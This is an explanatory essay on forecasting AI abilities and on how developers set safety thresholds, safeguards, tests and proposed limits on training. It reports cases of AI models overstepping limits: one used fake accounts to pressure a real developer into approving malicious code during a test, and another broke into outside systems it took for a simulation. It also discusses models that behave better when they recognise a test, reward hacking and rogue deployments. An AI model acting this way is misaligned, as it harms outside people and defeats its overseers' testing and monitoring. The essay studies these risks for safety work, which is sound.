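Researchers could save a lot of computing if they could guess which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether such guesses can be made in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. The forecaster reads a description of both ideas and predicts which did better on a set of benchmarks.

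The researchers recruited 25 experts on language models, five for each of five topics, to make predictions for 45 of these pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers.

| Who guessed | Correct on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
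| Trained model | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote did no better than chance. The trained model beat the best experts by only two pairs, though their score is biased upward because the researchers picked them after seeing the results. The model's 77 percent accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence that it had learned something, especially since models without the special training scored near chance. It also got 21 right out of 33 pairs that each included an unpublished idea, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

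Newer models can do part of this job without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs from eight machine learning competitions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 82 percent of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. It was worse at predicting the size of the effect, and all five models tested underestimated large effects. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to be harmful, and a harmful change may be easier to recognise than the weaker of two promising ideas.

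Records of earlier experiments can help more than extra reasoning. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles 2,653 experiments from nine research projects. In one project, the rank correlation between Claude Opus 5's predictions and the actual gains rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 with maximum reasoning. It rose to 0.89 when the model used little reasoning but was given 320 earlier results from the same project. Results from other projects also helped, though less, and could cause a simple statistical method to predict wrongly. Switching to a version of Muon had improved the model in most of the earlier projects, so the method predicted a gain in a project that already used Muon, where the change actually made the model worse.

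Part of every result is due to chance, which nobody can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn had AI models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and estimated how much chance affects the scores by running 24 of the experiments nine times each. A naive forecaster who always repeated the previous score had an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and even a perfect forecaster would have had an average error of at least 0.21. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90 percent of it by late 2030.

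### Is this alchemy?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018), he complained that researchers didn't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and had no rigorous way to choose between designs. He and his co-author Ben Recht later explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they had meant the word as a name for a method that produces practical results, not as an insult.

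In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun of Facebook called Rahimi's charge insulting and, worse, wrong. He thought inventing methods mattered as well as understanding them, and that inventions had almost always come before the theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He compared using only well-understood methods to looking for lost car keys under the streetlight.

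The optimizer comparison supports Rahimi's complaint about rigour. Researchers repeatedly reported large speed-ups because they had compared a new method with a poorly tuned old one, a mistake they could have avoided without any theory. *Google AI Expert*, a news report, describes remedies that Rahimi and several colleagues proposed in 2018, including removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. The word "alchemy" fits DataDecide less well, because the paper measures how often its method gives the wrong answer.

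LeCun was right that engineers needn't wait for an explanation. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, trained it with a variant of Muon while researchers still disagreed about how much Muon helped in models with one billion. But theory came first for copying settings from one model size to another, and it gave engineers a usable rule. Such a rule helps a model developer more than it would have helped a telescope maker, who could build a full-size telescope, look through it and try again.

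## Deciding on release and limits when abilities are known only after training

A developer that can't predict what its next model will do still has to decide whether to train it, who may use it, and which safeguards to apply. The largest companies test at set points and prepare safeguards before they know whether they will need them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to discuss limits that no company would cross until researchers can monitor models better.

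### Thresholds and margins

A safety framework is a company's published plan for handling dangerous AI abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. The usual example is helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company also states in the framework when it will test for such abilities and how it will respond to the results.

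| Framework | Name of the threshold | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as of May 2025 | Capability Threshold | Adds safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company can't show that it is far enough below |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical | Adds safeguards before release at High, and already during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Level | Runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level |

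Thresholds need a margin because a company learns about an ability only when it tests for it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods. If a model passes its test at 1 unit of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 3, the company will notice only at the next test, at 4. Anthropic therefore wanted its tests to flag a model while its effective compute was still six times below the dangerous level, a margin larger than the fourfold gap between tests.

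This margin works only if warning signs appear that far ahead of the ability, which is itself a forecast. Researchers who fine-tuned small models to forecast abilities could do so only about two to four times ahead in compute. A testing schedule based on pretraining compute would also miss a model like o1, which OpenAI apparently made by teaching an existing base model to reason. Anthropic later added a rule requiring new tests after six months of improvements in post-training and elicitation, regardless of compute.

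The thresholds can change too. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. By August it had revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Such changes can be reasonable, since a threshold written before anyone has seen the ability may prove too vague to apply. But outsiders can't rely much on a threshold that the company may move as its models approach it.

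### Claude Opus 4

In early 2025, Anthropic's CBRN weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, produce or use such weapons. That February, it judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the threshold to release with ordinary safeguards. But the model had improved somewhat on proxy tasks, which test skills that resemble parts of the real work, and Anthropic expected future models to come near the threshold soon.

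Anthropic decided to give its next frontier model stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed and expected the first version to have faults that only use would reveal.

That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. The document Anthropic published with the model describes an experiment in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, compared with 42 percent for those written with the smaller Claude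 Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for those written with Opus 4. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day with ordinary safeguards.

None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because a good plan on paper can still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know and might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Under its policy, the company had to apply safeguards unless it could rule the ability out. It also found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell whether the model has crossed it. Waiting for a clear answer would have meant either holding the model back or releasing it without safeguards.

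Anthropic aimed its new safeguards mainly at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably bypass a model's restrictions. An attacker would need answers to a long series of questions to make a weapon, so a trick that works only once is of little use. Separate language models, called classifiers, scan the questions and answers and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and planned to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of learning about one. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

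A thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without any classifiers, so Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its computers. For example, if the parameters took up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take about 28 hours, which would give security staff time to notice.

Anthropic based these preparations on a crude forecast that some model might soon cross the threshold. It did not need to know which model would do so or by how much. Two competitors made similar decisions within three months. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its High level for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind took extra precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an early-warning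 level for CBRN.

### Trials with beginners

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps beginners is to assign people at random to work with or without it, as in a drug trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes such a trial with 153 participants. Between June and August 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of participants who completed the core steps.

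Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about six times in a hundred. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

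That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial also had little power to detect a moderate effect. If language models had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have detected it less than a third of the time. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

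Trials are also slow. The researchers published their results in February 2026, about half a year after the trial ended, and the companies had released stronger models by then. RAND's earlier trial with GPT-4 had the same problem. Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run a trial that combined AI and biology, discusses the role of such trials in safety testing in one of METR's *Notes*.

A company can hardly run a new trial for every model, but it can still use an old one to interpret quicker tests. The models of mid-2025 did well on written biology tests but helped beginners little in the laboratory, so a high written score alone was poor evidence of danger at that time. Only another trial can establish whether this is still true for a later model.

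### Releasing a model to a few users first

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's leap in hacking ability. They used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Attackers can exploit the same software flaws that defenders want to fix, so it matters who finds them first. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

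A limited release works much like the early phases of a drug trial, but its first users aren't representative of later ones. A company trying to secure its software has little reason to look for ways around the safeguards, so its experience reveals more about what the model can do for defenders than about what attackers will try.

Limits on customers also don't restrict the developer's own use. Companies often use a new model for their own code and research before anyone outside sees it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment was about rogue deployments, in which agents would operate without their developer's knowledge or permission. If that is the main danger, the decision to use a model internally matters more than the decision to release it.

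After release, developers look for problems in records of what the model has done. Programs that search these records can be slower and more thorough than classifiers that have to run before the user sees an answer, but they run too late to prevent the harm. They also find only the problems someone thought to look for, in the records someone thought to search.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example from the company's own tests. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the real internet, and disclosed three break-ins at outside organisations. In August it found transcripts that the search had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first pass picked out 9.2 million (about 2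 percent) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to see in a test

A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests will almost certainly look safe in a test with 1,000 questions. If customers send it a million requests a day, about ten of its answers will be dangerous. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. A thousand tests without a failure therefore can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million requests.

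Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a better method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Instead of counting dangerous answers, they estimate how likely each question is to produce one. They can do this by asking the same question many times, or by calculating the probability the model gives to a particular dangerous answer. They then look at the questions with the highest probabilities, much as engineers use the worst floods on record to estimate how high a river might rise in a century. The highest probability tends to increase with the number of questions in a regular way:

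−ln(highest probability) = C × (number of questions)^(−k)

This has the same form as the formula OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's programming, with questions in place of compute. In an invented example, the left-hand side shrinks by a factor of 0.75 each time the number of questions grows tenfold:

| Number of questions | −ln(highest probability) | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.00 | 0.0006% |
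| 1,000 | 9.00 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 0.63% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 3.80 | 2.2% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably get no dangerous answers. Even if every question were as risky as the worst one, the chance of getting even one dangerous answer would be about 12 percent. But the riskiest of a million user questions would produce a dangerous answer 2.2 percent of the time, and someone who asked it ten times would have a 20 percent chance of getting one.

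Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power. Extrapolating this far is still easier than forecasting a new model's abilities, because the model stays the same and only the number of questions grows. The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers, so an attacker who looks for the worst question will find it sooner than the method predicts.

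### Models that recognise tests

Tests of a model's behaviour are useful only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere. In November 2026, Uzay Girit and two colleagues described in METR's notes using AI agents to explore 36 tests of capability and 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

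Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 percent. If its successor recognises 99 percent, they will measure 0.02 percent and may think the new model is ten times safer, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Anthropic have had a dispute of this kind. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure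 a real developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. More tests like the first one won't settle the question, because under either explanation we would expect a model to behave well in a test it can recognise.

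Models can also mistake reality for a test. In the four break-ins Anthropic disclosed, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude discounted the evidence that the systems it was attacking were real.

A test can miss an ability or a bad tendency because the testers may not have found the best prompts or tools, or because a model that knows it is being tested may hold back. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its risk report, that its models might have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Tests can also overstate an ability. METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed an automatic test.

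### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic claimed in its August report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

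The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could base their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither.

Their reason for thinking the risk low will weaken as models improve. If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, the company has to know when that stops being true, which requires either a forecast or a timely, reliable test. METR's next review, the November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), raises doubts about the tests. It examined the risk that AI might speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic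 risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So nearly four months later, well-informed experts still couldn't be sure which side of the threshold the models had been on.

### Limiting a number instead

Governments have often avoided this difficulty by regulating compute, which a developer knows before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a Californian law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws largely assume that more advanced abilities come from larger pretraining runs. If companies instead improve abilities by letting models reason for longer, the laws cover fewer of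 the important advances.

More efficient training causes the same problem. According to 机器之心, some of the 2026 Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier.

In November 2026, Pachocki suggested loss as a better basis for limits. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The companies would then set the next limit.

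Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse in the same range of losses where he expects new abilities. He also expects models in that range to become more aware that they are being trained or tested. He therefore wants companies to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them.

Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data as well as compute, whether people or AI systems made those improvements. It is also the quantity that companies can forecast best. A developer could work out before paying for a training run whether it would break a limit on loss, and could stop the run partway if the loss fell faster than expected. With a limit on abilities, the developer would have to train the model before finding out whether it broke the limit.

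Mowshowitz collected the first reactions to Pachocki's post. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone because so much recent progress had come from using compute more efficiently.

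Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's tokenizer would make its models seem much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's models. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki hadn't proposed a specific formula and that adjusting for tokens was easy. Davidmanheim answered that people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

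The choice of text is harder to fix. Anthropic can't test its models on OpenAI's private code, and a published text would soon end up in somebody's training data. The companies would probably need an outside body to keep a secret collection of text and test their models on it.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in a limit on loss, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

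Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. As a crude example, a developer whose model has a loss of 0.68 could submit a version for testing that takes 95 percent of each prediction from the real model and spreads the other 5 percent over nonsense. This would raise the measured loss by about 0.05, to 0.73, and the developer could go on using the original. An inspector would probably catch this, but would find it harder to catch a developer who left text resembling the test out of pretraining and taught the model the same material afterwards.

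He still worries that companies under such a limit would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with aims their developers didn't intend. A model rewarded for passing a badly designed task may learn to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make models harder to trust without making them less capable.

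Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, also point out that companies could keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. Once someone lifted the limit or stole the methods, the loss could fall very quickly. OpenAI's steep fall in loss in 2026 is an example of how that would look, if it did come from a two-year backlog of improvements. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models.

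Kaplan would track loss and three other measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

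A speed-up is hard to measure, though. On Anthropic's own capability index, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. The rate of progress therefore either nearly doubled or more than quadrupled, and a speed limit based on these scores would depend on where someone placed the break in the trend.

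### Would a cap change what the loss means?

According to the Lucas critique in economics, a pattern can break down once a policy relies on it. A cap on loss would very likely weaken the link between loss and ability in this way. The evidence for that link comes from years in which companies tried to make the loss as low as they could afford. Under a cap, they would instead try to get as much ability as possible from a fixed loss.

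Ivanov found that open models gained 6.9 index points a year at a constant loss. This suggests that a two-year cap would allow roughly 14 points of progress, nearly as much as the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1.

A cap could still be useful because it would slow one of the main routes to greater ability. The error would at least be in a known direction, since models under the cap would tend to be stronger than expected from their loss. Companies could allow for this by setting the limit at a higher loss, and so a lower ability, than they otherwise would, and by measuring the link between loss and ability again before each new limit. A cap would also distort that link less if it were kept short.

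Companies would have the same incentive to game Kaplan's measures. A company with a limit on ability scores could stay below it by testing carelessly, with poor prompts and few attempts, and users could still find the abilities its tests missed. Davidmanheim thinks a limit on pretraining alone is far from enough, but considers a base model's perplexity harder to game than most other measures. Using both kinds of measure would make cheating harder, because a very low loss combined with a mediocre ability score would be a reason to investigate.

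### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's parameters against theft and to improve its alignment. As with Opus 4, Anthropic acted without evidence that anything had gone wrong, but this time it acted before training rather than before release.

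Smaller experiments continue. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), thought people were overlooking other costly steps, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the wait would delay dangerous abilities and got a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks that Anthropic waits. A small effect is plausible even without a model, because the other companies are still training and Anthropic's researchers can use what they learn from small experiments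 as soon as the large run begins.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

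Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He prefers laws that slow development without stopping it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for such laws, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing how to align AI far more capable than people.
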